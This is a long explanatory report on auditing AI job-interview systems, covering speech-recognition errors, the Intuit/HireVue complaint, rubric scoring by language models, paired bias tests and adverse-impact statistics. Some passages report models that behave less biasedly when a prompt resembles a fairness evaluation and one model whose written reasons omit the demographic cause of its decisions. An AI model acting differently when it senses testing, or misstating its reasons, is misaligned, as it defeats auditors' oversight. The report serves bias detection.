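| System | White | African American | ChicanX (Mexican American) | Yakama |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | 7% | 9% | 13% | 12% |
| Apple | 14% | 24% | 24% | 24% |
| Google | 16% | 26% | 21% | 23% |
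| IBM | 21% | 21% | 35% | 23% |

Each group had only four speakers, who read words from a list, so the exact figures mean little for a job interview. Still, the choice of system mattered a lot. Amazon's error rate was highest for ChicanX speakers, at nearly double its rate for white speakers, but even that was lower than any other company's rate for white speakers.

Newer speech recognition systems haven't steadily reduced the disadvantage for minority accents. *Connecting the Dots* (2026) compares 16 prominent systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight collections of accented English. The systems were consistently accurate for mainstream American English, but the error rate for a minority accent sometimes rose from one generation of a system to the next, by as much as 65 percentage points. A vendor that upgrades its speech recognition could therefore make interviews much worse for some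 applicants while overall accuracy barely changes.

Speech recognition error rates vary so widely among deaf speakers that an average is a poor guide to how any one applicant will fare. In *Deaf and Hard of Hearing Access to Intelligent Personal Assistants* (2026), half of the deaf participants had no recognition errors when they spoke naturally to Amazon's Alexa. Two had an error rate of 100%, and the rest were between 0.6% and 31%. According to *EvolveCaptions* (2025), one reason for the failures is that developers train most commercial systems on fluent speech by people without disabilities.

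Human transcribers can also make many errors on impaired speech. *Personalized Automatic Speech Recognition for a Dysarthric and Tracheostomic Speaker* (2026) concerns a Czech speaker with dysarthria, a disorder of the muscles used in speech, and a surgical opening in the neck for breathing. Eight strangers transcribed short recordings and made more character errors than there were characters to transcribe. Four of the speaker's own assistants did better but still averaged a 71% character error rate.

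To measure how much transcription affects its scores, an employer can have people transcribe a sample of recordings from each group, then run the human and automatic transcripts through the same scoring program. If the human transcripts raise one group's scores more than another's, faulty transcription explains part of the gap between them.

### The complaint against Intuit and HireVue

In March 2025, Public Justice (2025), the American Civil Liberties Union and others filed a complaint on behalf of D.K., a deaf Pawnee woman, with Colorado's civil rights agency and the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. D.K. had worked for the financial software company Intuit since 2019, mostly during tax seasons, and applied in 2024 for promotion to seasonal manager. Intuit required a recorded interview on HireVue's platform.

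According to the *Complaint of Discrimination*, D.K. asked for captions by a trained person, and Intuit replied that the platform had subtitles she could switch on. When she started the interview, she found no subtitle option and had to rely on her browser's automatic captions for about a dozen video questions. Intuit rejected her, and a later email advised her to give more concise and direct answers and to "practice active listening".

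D.K.'s lawyers argue that she couldn't be sure what the questions were, and that software probably transcribed her deaf accent badly and scored the faulty text. They also say that software Intuit used earlier to measure how closely staff followed their scripts gave her low marks because it failed to recognise some of her words. Intuit moved her from phone calls to written chat.

Both companies denied the allegations. The claim about scoring is less certain than the claim about captions. The complaint describes what HireVue's platform can do, and D.K. inferred from the email's generic wording that software had written it. If people judged her answers, speech-recognition errors may not have contributed to the rejection. The claim about captions doesn't depend on who scored her, because an applicant who can't follow the questions is at a disadvantage under any scoring method.

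### Models trained on human ratings

To build earlier scoring programs, developers collected thousands of answers, had experts rate them, and trained a model to predict the ratings of new ones. *Developing and Validating Automated Scoring for an Audio Constructed Response Simulation* describes one such program at a large technology company. Experts rated spoken answers by 3,174 recently hired professionals on anchored scales, and the model's scores correlated between .66 and .74 with the experts' ratings.

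*Psychometric Properties of Automated Video Interview Competency Assessments* (Liff, Mondragon and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar correlation with human ratings (.66), and a correlation of .72 between the first and second scores of people who took the interview twice. The correlation with job performance was .24, somewhat below the raw average of .32 for structured interviews conducted by people.

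Some early systems also analysed faces and voices. SIOP's *Research Brief of Hickman et al.'s 2022 Automated Video Interview Personality Assessments* covers models that could use facial expressions, head position, pitch and loudness. Most of the models trained on interviewers' judgments relied more on verbal behaviour, such as the length of answers, so facial analysis seems to have added little. It was also risky, because a facial palsy or a different habit of eye contact can change a candidate's expression without affecting their work.

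HireVue announced in January 2021 that it had stopped analysing faces, but according to *Expecting Too Much, Getting Too Little* (Sakib, Rayasam and Dey, 2026), many platforms now try to infer emotion from faces and voices, often based on unvalidated assumptions. An employer should ask its vendor exactly what data the scoring program receives.

### Language models with a rubric

A language model can score an answer from the question, the transcript and the rubric, without a training set of human ratings. Employers can therefore easily add questions for a new job, but the scores depend on the model and the wording of the instructions. According to Alsayed (2026), in *When AI Should Not Decide*, Stockdale, Hickman and Liu (2026) examined how the choice of model, the prompt and the evaluation design affect interview scoring.

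When scoring conversations, language models can agree with human experts about as well as the experts agree with each other. In *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026), people held conversations designed to reveal their skill in conflict resolution and project management. Agreement between two human experts was between .45 and .64, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the model agreed with the experts to a similar degree. But the experts found these skills hard to rate even after several rounds of practice, so matching them is a modest achievement.

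In *Automated Multiple Mini Interview (MMI) Scoring*, Huynh, Guerin and Callwood (2026) studied short selection interviews that test qualities such as empathy and ethical judgment. Automated scores agreed more closely with human scores when one step cleaned up the transcript and others scored each criterion separately. In hiring, the clean-up step needs checking, because a model that repairs a garbled sentence by guessing what the applicant meant may invent a good answer or remove one. The cleaned-up transcript will then look more trustworthy than the original.

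Separate scores may not measure separate skills. *The Construct Validity of Automated Written Interview Competency Assessments* reports that a model's scores for collaboration, communication, leadership and critical thinking were substantially correlated with one another. Some of this correlation may reflect real overlap between the skills, but the same pattern would appear if the model scored well-written answers higher on every skill.

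A scoring rubric can favor applicants who sound confident. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) tests this with hedged and confident versions of interview answers. A model rates each answer for clarity, relevance and depth, and is told to reserve the top score for applicants who show a skill "accurately, consistently, independently". If an applicant says "I think I searched by address", the model might mistake caution for a lack of clarity or independence. The model later makes a hiring decision based on all the answers and its earlier ratings and explanations, so a penalty for hedging could affect the result twice.

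The scoring formula can magnify the effect of small transcription errors. In Avery and colleagues' experiment, the program rated each of five answers for communication and for one other skill. If the overall score is the average of all ten ratings, communication makes up half of it. Transcription errors that lowered every communication rating by one point would then lower the overall score by half a point, even if the other ratings stayed the same.

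Scores can also change from run to run or from model to model. *Scale Collapse, Model Disagreement, and False Precision* (2026) reports 4,600 ratings of ten interview answers by nine models, on a five-point scale from "No Hire" to "Strong Hire". Of these ratings, 77% were "Leaning Hire" and none were "No Hire". The reliability of repeated ratings ranged from .16 to .85, depending on the model.

The test exaggerates some of these faults. All ten answers came from a popular collection of recommended answers, so a good rater might also have given them similar ratings. Similar answers also lower this measure of reliability, because it compares how inconsistent the ratings are with how much the answers differ. The prompt named the five ratings but didn't describe what kind of answer earns each one.

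The disagreement between models is harder to dismiss. GPT-5.4-pro always rated the answer about tough feedback "Leaning No Hire", while GPT-5.4-mini always rated it "Leaning Hire". If an employer's cut-off falls between those two ratings, changing the model reverses the decision.

### Answers with too little evidence

If Ana says only that she "sorted it out", her answer gives too little evidence to judge how well she solves problems. A scale from 1 to 5 has no option for "can't tell", so she will probably get a low score. *Automating Personality-Based Employment Interviews*, which describes a chatbot interviewer, notes that short answers without context can make scoring less accurate. In Avery and colleagues' experiment, 25 applicants finished the interview but received no AI score because their answers were too short. This becomes a fairness problem if one group says less to a machine,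 or if the transcription software drops more of that group's words.

Alsayed tested whether a model could decline to judge such answers. GPT-5.4-mini wrote 540 interview answers, some meant to show competence, some to show poor practice, and some to give too little evidence to tell. Each came in three styles. The evaluator could advance the applicant, reject them or defer the decision.

In one approach, the model gave numerical scores and deferred when the average fell in the middle. In another, it classed the evidence on each criterion as positive, negative or insufficient. The strictest version also required a quotation from the answer and deferred if differently worded versions of the same answer led to different decisions. On the final 216 answers, the results were:

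| Approach | Share of answers decided | Disagreement with the reference among those decided |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Numerical scores | 71.3% | 1.95% |
| Classes of evidence | 92.6% | 4.5% |
| Classes of evidence, quotations and wording check | 85.2% | 3.8% |

The simplest method disagreed least but also decided the fewest cases. The wording check withheld 11 more decisions, ten of which had matched the reference. In each of those ten cases, the evaluator had advanced two versions of an answer and deferred on the third, so the check blocked all three.

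Wording sometimes changed the outcome. In an earlier round, the evaluator advanced one version of an answer about duplicate orders and rejected the other two. The benchmark is weak evidence about accuracy because the answers were artificial, the reference decisions came mostly from the same family of models, and no independent experts checked them. Of the 216 final answers, 72 were supposed to contain too little evidence, yet only 22 of the reference decisions were deferrals. Either many of those 72 answers contained enough evidence after all, or the model behind the reference decisions often decided when it should have deferred.

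A live interviewer can do better by asking a permitted follow-up question while the applicant is still there. If the evidence is still thin after that, a deferral helps only if somebody is responsible for gathering more. Otherwise, as Alsayed points out, it just moves the uncertainty to another part of the hiring process.

### Why agreement with people isn't enough

If human raters mark one group down unfairly, a scoring program that copies them perfectly will do the same. It will still show perfect agreement with the raters, and vendors often present such agreement as evidence that a program works.

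Agreement figures are also poor at detecting bias that a program copies from human raters. Suppose half the applicants have a particular accent, and raters score them half a standard deviation too low for answers of the same quality. A program that copied the raters exactly would have a correlation of 1.00 with them, while one that measured answer quality perfectly and ignored accent would have a correlation of 1 / √(1 + 0.5² × 0.25), or about .97. The fair program would look slightly worse, and few employers would investigate such a small gap.

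A rubric that describes concrete actions, such as finding the missing claim, reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. The model still has to interpret the words, and it learned what counts as a professional answer from people's writing and expressed preferences.

Programs trained on human ratings don't always rank groups the way the recruiters they replace do. Avery and colleagues' program learned from expert ratings but ranked women higher than the recruiters did. The researchers also found no difference by sex or race in how the scores predicted later career outcomes. That is only mildly reassuring, because employers' own biases affect who gets a new job.

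### What human reviewers add

The field experiments provide only indirect evidence on whether recruiters catch the software's mistakes, as an employer may hope they will. Recruiters in Aka and colleagues' study largely accepted the software's pass labels. The best test would be to show recruiters the same interviews with different machine scores and measure how much their judgments changed.

In Avery and colleagues' experiment, recruiters never saw the AI's scores. Their ratings correlated at .43 with the AI's, compared with .66 among recruiters who rated the same 100 applicants. Independent reviewers therefore disagree with the AI fairly often. If an employer's reviewers approve 98% of the AI's scores, they may well be copying it.

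Reviewers also make errors. The recruiters' scores drifted over the working day, and later scores predicted less accurately who would find a new job. A second opinion is useful mainly if its errors differ from the software's, so the reviewer has to form it separately.

A reviewer should listen to the recording and score the answers before seeing the software's scores. A reviewer who only reads the transcript can't tell that Ana said "didn't". The sample also has to include applicants whom the software rejected, or nobody will find its mistaken rejections.

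An employer can test its reviewers by planting wrong scores in a practice set of past interviews. If the reviewers catch 12 of 40 wrong scores, their true detection rate is probably between 18% and 45%, which is too low for the employer to rely on them as its main safeguard.

### Accommodations and comparable scores

Some applicants need a different interview format because no amount of review will make the standard one work for them. The complaint against Intuit invokes a duty under the Americans with Disabilities Act to use tests that reflect an applicant's skills rather than their disability. D.K.'s invitation listed an address for technical support but gave no information about accommodations. She knew how to ask for them only because she already worked at Intuit, and an outside applicant might have given up.

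An alternative format should measure the same skills, ask questions of the same substance and difficulty, give the same chances to explain an answer, and use the same rubric. The channel and timing can change. Ana could read the question about the angry customer and type her reply, and the insurer could still judge whether she found a way to solve the problem. She should also get any follow-up question that a speaking applicant would get.

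If the insurer needs staff who can explain a policy by phone, it could assess that skill separately, with whatever equipment or relay service the employee would use at work. Spoken fluency shouldn't affect the other ratings. The insurer should also check that the job requires speech. According to the complaint, D.K. received bonuses every year after Intuit moved her from calls to chat.

Simple changes offered to every applicant can reduce the number of special arrangements. Sakib and colleagues found reports of exclusion among neurodivergent applicants, and tested letting people edit or re-record their answers in a study with 180 participants. Editing increased participants' sense of control and competence, while re-recording was useful but sometimes frustrating. In a hiring interview, unlimited editing would favour people with more time or help. It would be fairer to let every applicant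 correct transcription errors, with the corrections checked against the recording.

If a recruiter scores typed answers while software scores everyone else's, the same score may mean different things. In Avery and colleagues' experiment, nearly half of the human scores fell between 3 and 4 out of 5, while the AI's scores were more spread out. A cut-off of 4.3 might therefore exclude almost everyone a person scored. The recruiter should also score a random sample of ordinary interviews, so that the employer can compare the rank of an applicant who typed within that sample instead of the raw score.

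Few employers will have enough accommodated applicants to test whether the alternative format predicts job performance as well as the standard one. They could instead ask volunteers to answer equivalent questions in both formats. If scores in the two formats correlate at .60, about 160 volunteers would give an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 0.2 standard deviations. Some of the volunteers should be people who would need the alternative format, because testing only people without disabilities could show whether typing is easier or harder than speaking but not whether the format works for a deaf applicant.

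## Testing whether an AI interviewer treats similar candidates differently

A paired test checks for disparate treatment by running an AI interviewer twice with the same answers, changing only a name, a voice or a stated background, and comparing what the system does. If the insurer's interviewer would have treated Ana differently had she been a man called Daniel, a paired test can reveal it.

Researchers developed the method on human employers, mostly by sending out fictitious résumés under different names, but sometimes by sending people. In *Formal and Interpersonal Discrimination* (Hebl, Foster and colleagues, 2002), actors wearing a hat that read either "gay and proud" or "Texan and proud" applied for jobs in Texas shops. The hat made no difference to callbacks, but the actors met more hostility when it said "gay and proud". An AI interviewer could show the same pattern, so its scores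 and its conduct need separate tests.

### Testing the scores

A test of the scoring program has four steps:

1. Collect a few hundred transcripts, from weak to strong, and remove anything else that identifies the candidate.
2. Make two copies of each, for example one with a woman's name and one with a man's. Use many names, so that the result doesn't depend on one or two.
3. Score every copy separately, with the same model, prompt and settings that real applicants get.
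4. Subtract one score from the other within each pair, and average the differences.

If the average difference is d, the standard deviation of the differences is s and there are n pairs, the 95% confidence interval is:

d ± 1.96 × s / √n

Pairing makes the test much more precise. With 200 pairs and an s of 0.40 points on a five-point scale, the margin of error is about 0.06 points. If the employer instead compared 200 women with 200 different men, and scores in each group had a standard deviation of 0.90, the margin would be about 0.18. Even with pairing, the employer needs about 500 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.05 points. An employer that finds no significant gap should therefore report the interval, which shows how large a gap the test could have missed.

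For pass-or-fail decisions, only the pairs with different outcomes carry information. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave GPT-3.5-turbo, a 2023 model, 24,024 pairs of applicant profiles. In 953 pairs it passed only the candidate with a typically white name, and in 443 only the one with a typically Black name. The gap is (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.1 percentage points. McNemar's test checks whether the two counts, b and c, differ by more than chance:

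(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = 509² / 1,396 ≈ 186

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time.

If the real system ranks candidates side by side, the test has to rank them that way too and rotate their order. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, showed four models pairs of résumés, and all four picked the stronger résumé more often when it came second. Two of the models picked the stronger résumé less than half the time when it came first.

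### Testing the conversation

A program tests the interviewer's conduct by playing a scripted candidate in a complete live interview. The script needs a prepared answer for each topic and some details that the candidate mentions only if asked. For example, a scripted Ana would explain how she found the missing claim only if the interviewer asked what happened next. Without such details, a follow-up question couldn't help the candidate, and the test would miss the harm of not getting one.

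The employer then compares the number of follow-ups, hints and personal questions, the length of the AI's turns, and whether the AI ended the interview early. People who can't see the candidate's name should rate the tone and decide what counts as a hint.

Two interviews with the same script will differ somewhat even under the same name. The employer should therefore also run pairs in which both names are from the same group, such as two women's names, to see how much variation to expect by chance.

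An employer should also check that its test can detect a known fault. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, planted gaps of known size in rankings of medical patients. Their method estimated a planted gap of 0.50 at 0.48, but its estimate for a planted gap of 0.10 was too uncertain to rule out zero. An employer could instruct a copy of its interviewer to skip one in five follow-up questions for women, then check whether the test detects the difference.

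### A worked example

Suppose the insurer tests its chat interviewer with men's and women's names. All the numbers are invented.

| Measure | Women's names | Men's names | Difference | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score on identical transcripts, 200 pairs | 3.42 | 3.43 | 0.01 | −0.05 to 0.07 |
| Follow-ups per live interview, 100 pairs | 3.2 | 4.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 to 1.3 |
| Score after a live interview, 100 pairs | 3.36 | 3.47 | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.20 |

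The scoring program gives identical transcripts almost the same score, but the interviewer asks candidates with men's names about 0.9 more follow-up questions than candidates with women's names. If each extra follow-up brings out a detail worth one point on one of eight questions, the difference adds 0.9 / 8, or about 0.11 points, to the men's overall scores. If overall scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, a cut-off that passes half of the men would pass about 41% of equally good women.

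An insurer that tested only finished transcripts would have missed this, because the unequal treatment happens before there is a transcript to score.

The more measures an employer compares, the more likely it is to find a gap by chance. With five independent measures and no real differences, there is a 23% chance that at least one will look significant at the 5% level. The employer should choose its main measure before running the test, and repeat the test if a different measure gives an unexpected result.

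### What résumé experiments have found

Most paired tests of language models concern résumés, not interviews. Their results depend on the model, the prompt and the question.

Gao and colleagues tested 14 models on short applicant profiles. These four illustrate the range (gaps are in percentage points):

| Model | Race gap | Sex gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | 2.12 in favour of white names | 1.92 in favour of men |
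| Claude 3 Haiku (2024) | No clear gap | 5.80 in favour of women |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (2025) | 1.04 in favour of Black names | 2.12 in favour of women |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | No clear gap | No clear gap |

None of the 13 newer models clearly favoured white names, and nine favoured Black names by 0.4 to 3.0 points. Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models. That may be right, but GPT-3.5-turbo was the only 2023 model they tested.

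Their prompt gave the model little more than a job title, a company, a location and a profile. Adding realistic detail can change the result, as Karvonen and Marks (2025) found in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. With simple prompts that told the model not to discriminate, the gaps were small, under 2% in the open models. When they added a company's name, location and description of its culture, and kept the instruction against bias, the gap in Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model rose from 2% to 11%. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed racial gaps of 6% to 9% when the prompt included details about Meta. The largest gaps in interview rates reached 12% and consistently favoured Black over white candidates and women over men.

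The gaps persisted after the researchers removed the language about diversity from Meta's description. The racial gap disappeared when the models had to reason in writing before answering. It came back when the researchers also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates, an instruction that an employer with thousands of applicants might well use.

In one test of Claude 4 Sonnet, changing the demographic signal reversed the decision on 63 résumés, and none of the model's written explanations mentioned race or sex. Recruiters therefore can't rely on a model's stated reasons for a rejection to detect discrimination.

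Karvonen and Marks had more success changing the model's internal calculations. They found the direction in its internal activity that separated, say, male from female examples, and shifted the activity for every candidate to the midpoint. This usually reduced the gaps to under 1%, and always to under 2.5%. The method requires access to the model's internals, which an employer that rents a commercial model doesn't have.

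Vohra and Ravikiran's results for newer models look more reassuring. They sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. None of their 36 planned comparisons by race showed a significant gap after they corrected for the number of comparisons. In hiring, the gap in shortlisting was 0.2 percentage points, well within the range expected by chance.

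But they used minimal prompts, and Karvonen and Marks had also found little bias with simple prompts. The newer models may be fairer, or the test may have been too simple to reveal their bias. Running the realistic prompts on the newer models would help settle which. Until somebody does, a vendor's good result with a bare prompt is weak evidence about an interviewer whose instructions describe the company, the job and a strict cut-off.

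Studies also differ on which groups models favour. Roy and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by An and colleagues in which several models gave higher scores to women's names but lower scores to Black men's names. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), five models scored 2,976 pairs of résumés in a Japanese setting and gave women's names an average of 0.16 points more (interval 0.12 to 0.20). *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models were up to three times more likely to hire women than men with the same résumé, yet recommended paying women less, in some cases about 89 cents for every dollar paid to men. An employer that tested only hiring decisions would conclude that the model favoured women and would miss the pay gap.

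### Averages can hide unstable scores

A system can have no average gap between groups and still give very different scores to candidates who differ only in surname. Roy and colleagues compared surnames associated with India's protected castes and tribes with other surnames and found no significant overall effect. But after they removed two required qualifications from a résumé for an IT job, one model gave "Pooja Nadar" 55 out of 100 and "Pooja Duraisamy" 78. In another case, a name from the protected group received 78 and a comparison name received 55.

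The researchers picked out these pairs after seeing the results, so the pairs don't show how common such differences are. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) found the same pattern more systematically with model-written summaries of résumés. Changing the candidate's name altered some individual scores even where the group averages matched.

An employer should report how often the decision changes within a pair, as well as the average gap. If decisions change in 6% of pairs when the group changes and also in 6% when it stays the same, the scoring is unreliable, but the test hasn't found discrimination.

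### What interview experiments have found

There is much less evidence from interviews. Rao, Venkatesan and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Filters*, took 50 transcripts of recorded practice interviews with Indian students and made eight versions of each, with names that varied by sex, caste and region. GPT-4o scored all 400 versions. Caste and region had no significant effect. Scores differed slightly by sex on two of the four measures, but the differences weren't significant in follow-up comparisons. With only 50 transcripts and one model, the study could have missed a small effect.

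The same researchers found a large gap when they compared different people. They removed names and places from 99 Indian and 95 British transcripts, and both GPT-4o and Gemini Flash 1.5 rated the Indian candidates as less hireable. When they adjusted for features such as vocabulary and sentence length, the gap was still 0.44 points out of 5.

Because this isn't a paired test, the gap may have causes other than unequal treatment. The Indian candidates were all students aged 18 to 23. Everyone in the British group spoke English as a first language, and half were 30 or older and may have had more work experience to describe. The models may have given lower scores to Indian ways of speaking, the British answers may have been better, or both. To separate these explanations, people who know the job could rate the content of the answers without knowing where the candidates came from. Someone could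 also rewrite each answer in the other variety of English without changing its content, then score it again.

Changing candidates' names is a poor way to test for bias against how they speak. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) suggests that models may over-correct when they see a minority name but still penalise a minority dialect. If so, an AI interviewer could pass a test based on names and still treat real applicants who speak a minority dialect worse.

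### Changing the voice

If the language model reads only a transcript, an accent can affect the interview only through recognition errors and the detection of pauses. Newer models that process sound directly also receive the accent and pitch, so they could respond differently even when they recognize every word correctly.

The best evidence on whether AI interviewers treat similar candidates differently comes from a study of general advice, not job interviews. In *The Voice Behind the Words*, Bokkahalli Satish, Minixhofer and colleagues (2026) used voice cloning to produce the same questions in six accents, each with one male and one female voice. Three speech models gave 2,880 replies. Another model rated their helpfulness from 1 to 5, with no information about which voice had asked. Replies averaged 3.15 for the Eastern European woman's voice and 3.62 for the southern British woman's.

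Tone barely differed, and the judging model rated 88% of the pairs of replies it compared as equally respectful. The less helpful replies were mostly polite but shorter and more generic. Similarly, an AI interviewer might ask one candidate "Could you say more?" and another "What did you do when he refused?" Both count as follow-ups, but the second is more useful, so an employer has to compare the quality of follow-ups as well as their number.

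The judging model's ratings showed no significant effect of accent overall, but 18 people who compared the replies rated the ones given to speakers with Eastern European and Chinese accents significantly lower than the ones given to speakers with an American accent. An employer that uses only a model to rate its interviewer's conduct could therefore miss a real gap. The experiment can't establish that accent caused the difference, because each combination of accent and sex had only one voice, and something else about that voice or its synthetic copy might have mattered.

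Simple automatic measures can conflict. In *From Seeing it to Experiencing it* (Bokkahalli Satish, Teleki and colleagues, 2026), one model's replies to the Eastern European woman's voice were closer in meaning to the question than its replies to the man's, but they were 18 words shorter on average. Neither measure shows which reply was better, so a person has to read the replies.

A change of voice can also change how many words the software gets wrong. In *The Voice Behind the Words*, two of the three models transcribed every accent with error rates between about 6% and 9%, so transcription errors probably don't explain differences in their replies. The third had error rates from 15% to 116%, partly because it sometimes answered the question instead of transcribing it. If an AI interviewer works from transcripts, running each pair again with human transcripts will show how much of any gap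 comes from speech recognition.

### What a name signals

A name can suggest social class as well as race or sex. *AgentFairBench* (2026) asked four models what a set of names suggested. The models identified the intended race every time. One model also associated 93% of the typically Black names with lower social status, while another associated none of them with it, and no model did so for a typically white name. A difference in how an AI interviewer treats candidates with typically Black and typically white names could therefore reflect class, race or both.

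Testers can reduce this problem by choosing names that people perceive as similar in class and by adding pairs that differ in class but not race. They can't remove it completely because a name rarely signals only one thing, as *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) points out. The result still matters to an employer, since nothing about a name justifies treating identical answers differently.

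### Whether the model recognises the test

A model may behave better if its input looks like a fairness test. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models four applications that were identical except for names associated with different races, the models ranked all four equally every time. When asked afterwards what the request was for, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias in 89% of cases. But they also ranked applications equally when only a hobby or a neighbourhood differed, so the ties don't prove that the models had a hidden preference.

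Asking a model whether it noticed a test can also give misleading results. When given a multiple-choice question, models identified 70% of the disguised tests as fairness tests, but also 74% of the control cases, which had no difference in race. When they answered in their own words, they mentioned fairness or bias in only 2% of the disguised tests.

Telling a model about a test can change its behaviour. In *Value Leakage* (2026), an experiment unrelated to hiring, a note saying that the prompt was part of an evaluation greatly reduced bias in almost all the models. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025) suggests a simpler explanation, that test-like wording changes the results because such prompts differ from the other text in a model's training. Whatever the reason, an employer should run the test through the ordinary application system, one candidate at a time, with the two candidates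 in each pair well apart and no mention of fairness testing in the prompt.

### Comparing follow-ups among real applicants

Scripted candidates can't reproduce everything real applicants do, such as keeping quiet about a question that makes them uncomfortable, so an employer should also compare how its AI interviewer treats real applicants in different groups.

The share of incomplete answers that get a follow-up is a better measure of equal treatment than the number of follow-ups. Suppose men leave an average of three answers incomplete and women leave two, and the interviewer follows up on half of the incomplete answers from each group. Men would get 1.5 follow-ups per interview and women 1.0, even though the interviewer applied the same rule to both. People who don't know the applicant's group should judge which answers were incomplete.

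Researchers too can mistakenly compare groups with different applications. In one of Vohra and Ravikiran's side experiments, Black names seemed to score 0.32 points lower after a change in wording, but the two groups had received different applications. When the comparison used the same applications, the effect shrank to 0.01.

### How an avatar's appearance affects candidates

*Skin-Deep Bias* (Lau, Stark and colleagues, 2026) studied how the lifelike on-screen face that some AI interviewers have affects candidates' sense of fairness. The 215 participants, who all identified as Black or white and as men or women, had a short spoken interview for an imaginary customer-support job. The researchers randomly assigned each participant an avatar that matched their race, their sex, both or neither. GPT-4o-mini wrote the avatar's side of the conversation, and the avatar then rejected everyone with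 the same scripted message.

Participants interviewed by an avatar of another race agreed more strongly that their ethnicity had influenced their treatment (2.19 versus 1.82 out of 5). Both averages are below the midpoint, so most people probably didn't feel discriminated against. Participants who shared only race or only sex with the avatar rated the outcome less fair (about 2.6) than those who shared both or neither (about 2.9). Matching had no significant effect on trust, which participants rated before they learned of the rejection.

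The differences are small and the researchers compared many measures, so some could be due to chance. They also concern candidates' feelings rather than the system's behavior. Everyone received the same rejection, and a candidate who suspects bias can't see how the interviewer would have treated someone else. To find that out, the employer would have to run the same scripted candidates with each avatar and compare the interviewer's questions.

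Every interviewer in the experiment had a face, so the results don't show whether removing the avatar would make candidates feel more fairly treated. An employer could test that cheaply by assigning some applicants to a voice-only version and asking all applicants the same questions about fairness afterwards.

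## Measuring adverse impact with the four-fifths rule and significance tests

A paired test that changes only names will miss some disadvantages, such as speech recognition errors caused by one group's accent. To find adverse impact, the employer has to count how many people in each group pass, then work out how large any gap is and whether chance could explain it.

### The impact ratio

The usual measure of the gap's size is the impact ratio:

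impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ selection rate of the group with the highest rate

*Questions & Answers*, a guide to the Uniform Guidelines by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and four other federal agencies, gives the example of an employer that hires 60% of white applicants, 51% of Black applicants, 48% of Hispanic applicants and 45% of American Indian applicants. The impact ratios are 51/60 = 0.85, 48/60 = 0.80 and 45/60 = 0.75. Under the four-fifths rule, only the American Indian ratio signals adverse impact, because it is the only one below 0.80.

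The four-fifths rule comes from section 4(D) of the Uniform Guidelines, now 29 CFR 1607.4(D), and is worded cautiously. Federal agencies will "generally" regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest rate as evidence of adverse impact, and will generally not regard a rate above that threshold as such evidence (EEOC, 2024).

A gap in selection rates that passes the four-fifths rule can still count as adverse impact if it is "significant in both statistical and practical terms", or if the employer's actions discouraged one group of applicants more than others. A gap that fails the rule may not count if the numbers are small and the difference isn't statistically significant, or if a special recruiting drive brought in an unusual mix of applicants. An employer with too few applicants for a reliable result can look at a longer period, or at results from the same procedure in similar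 circumstances elsewhere, so a vendor's data from other customers could be relevant.

The Uniform Guidelines cover race, sex and ethnicity, but not age or disability. An employer can calculate the same ratio for older or deaf applicants if it has the data. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the agency is close to withdrawing its disparate-impact guidelines, but employers could still calculate the ratio without them.

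### Whether luck could explain the gap

Even if an interviewer is equally likely to pass people from two groups, their selection rates will rarely match exactly. The two-proportion z-test measures how surprising the observed gap would be in that case:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √(p × (1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants in each group, and p is the selection rate for both groups combined. If there were no underlying difference, z would fall outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 only 5% of the time. By convention, a result outside that range is statistically significant.

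Lawyers often describe z as a number of standard deviations. IPMA-HR, an association of public-sector personnel staff, warns against confusing these with the standard deviations used to measure gaps in average scores. The same gap of 0.23 standard deviations in interview scores might produce a z of 1 at a small company and 10 at a very large one.

The z-test relies on an approximation that becomes inaccurate when numbers are small. The usual advice is to switch to Fisher's exact test if the expected number of passes or failures in either group is below about five. The expected number of passes is the group's size multiplied by the overall selection rate.

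Fisher's test considers every way the same number of passes could have been split between the two groups. Suppose an employer hires 3 of 20 men and 1 of 10 women, another example from the EEOC. The impact ratio is 0.67. If the employer had chosen four of the 30 applicants at random, the expected number of women hired would be 1.3, and one or none would be hired 59% of the time. The agencies would not treat this as adverse impact without more evidence.

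### Three results

The impact ratio and the z-test can disagree, as three invented results show. The shortfall is how many more people in group B would have passed at group A's rate.

| Group A passes | Group B passes | Impact ratio | 95% interval for the ratio | z | Shortfall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 300 of 600 | 72 of 200 | 0.72 | 0.59 to 0.88 | 3.4 | 28 |
| 10 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 0.70 | 0.33 to 1.47 | 1.0 | 3 |
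| 5,000 of 10,000 | 4,700 of 10,000 | 0.94 | 0.91 to 0.97 | 4.2 | 300 |

With 300 of 600 passing against 72 of 200, the selection rates are 50% and 36%. The overall rate is 372/800, or 0.465, so:

z = 0.14 / √(0.465 × 0.535 × (1/600 + 1/200)) ≈ 3.4

Chance would produce a gap this large less than once in 1,000 times. The ratio is also below 0.80, so both methods point to adverse impact.

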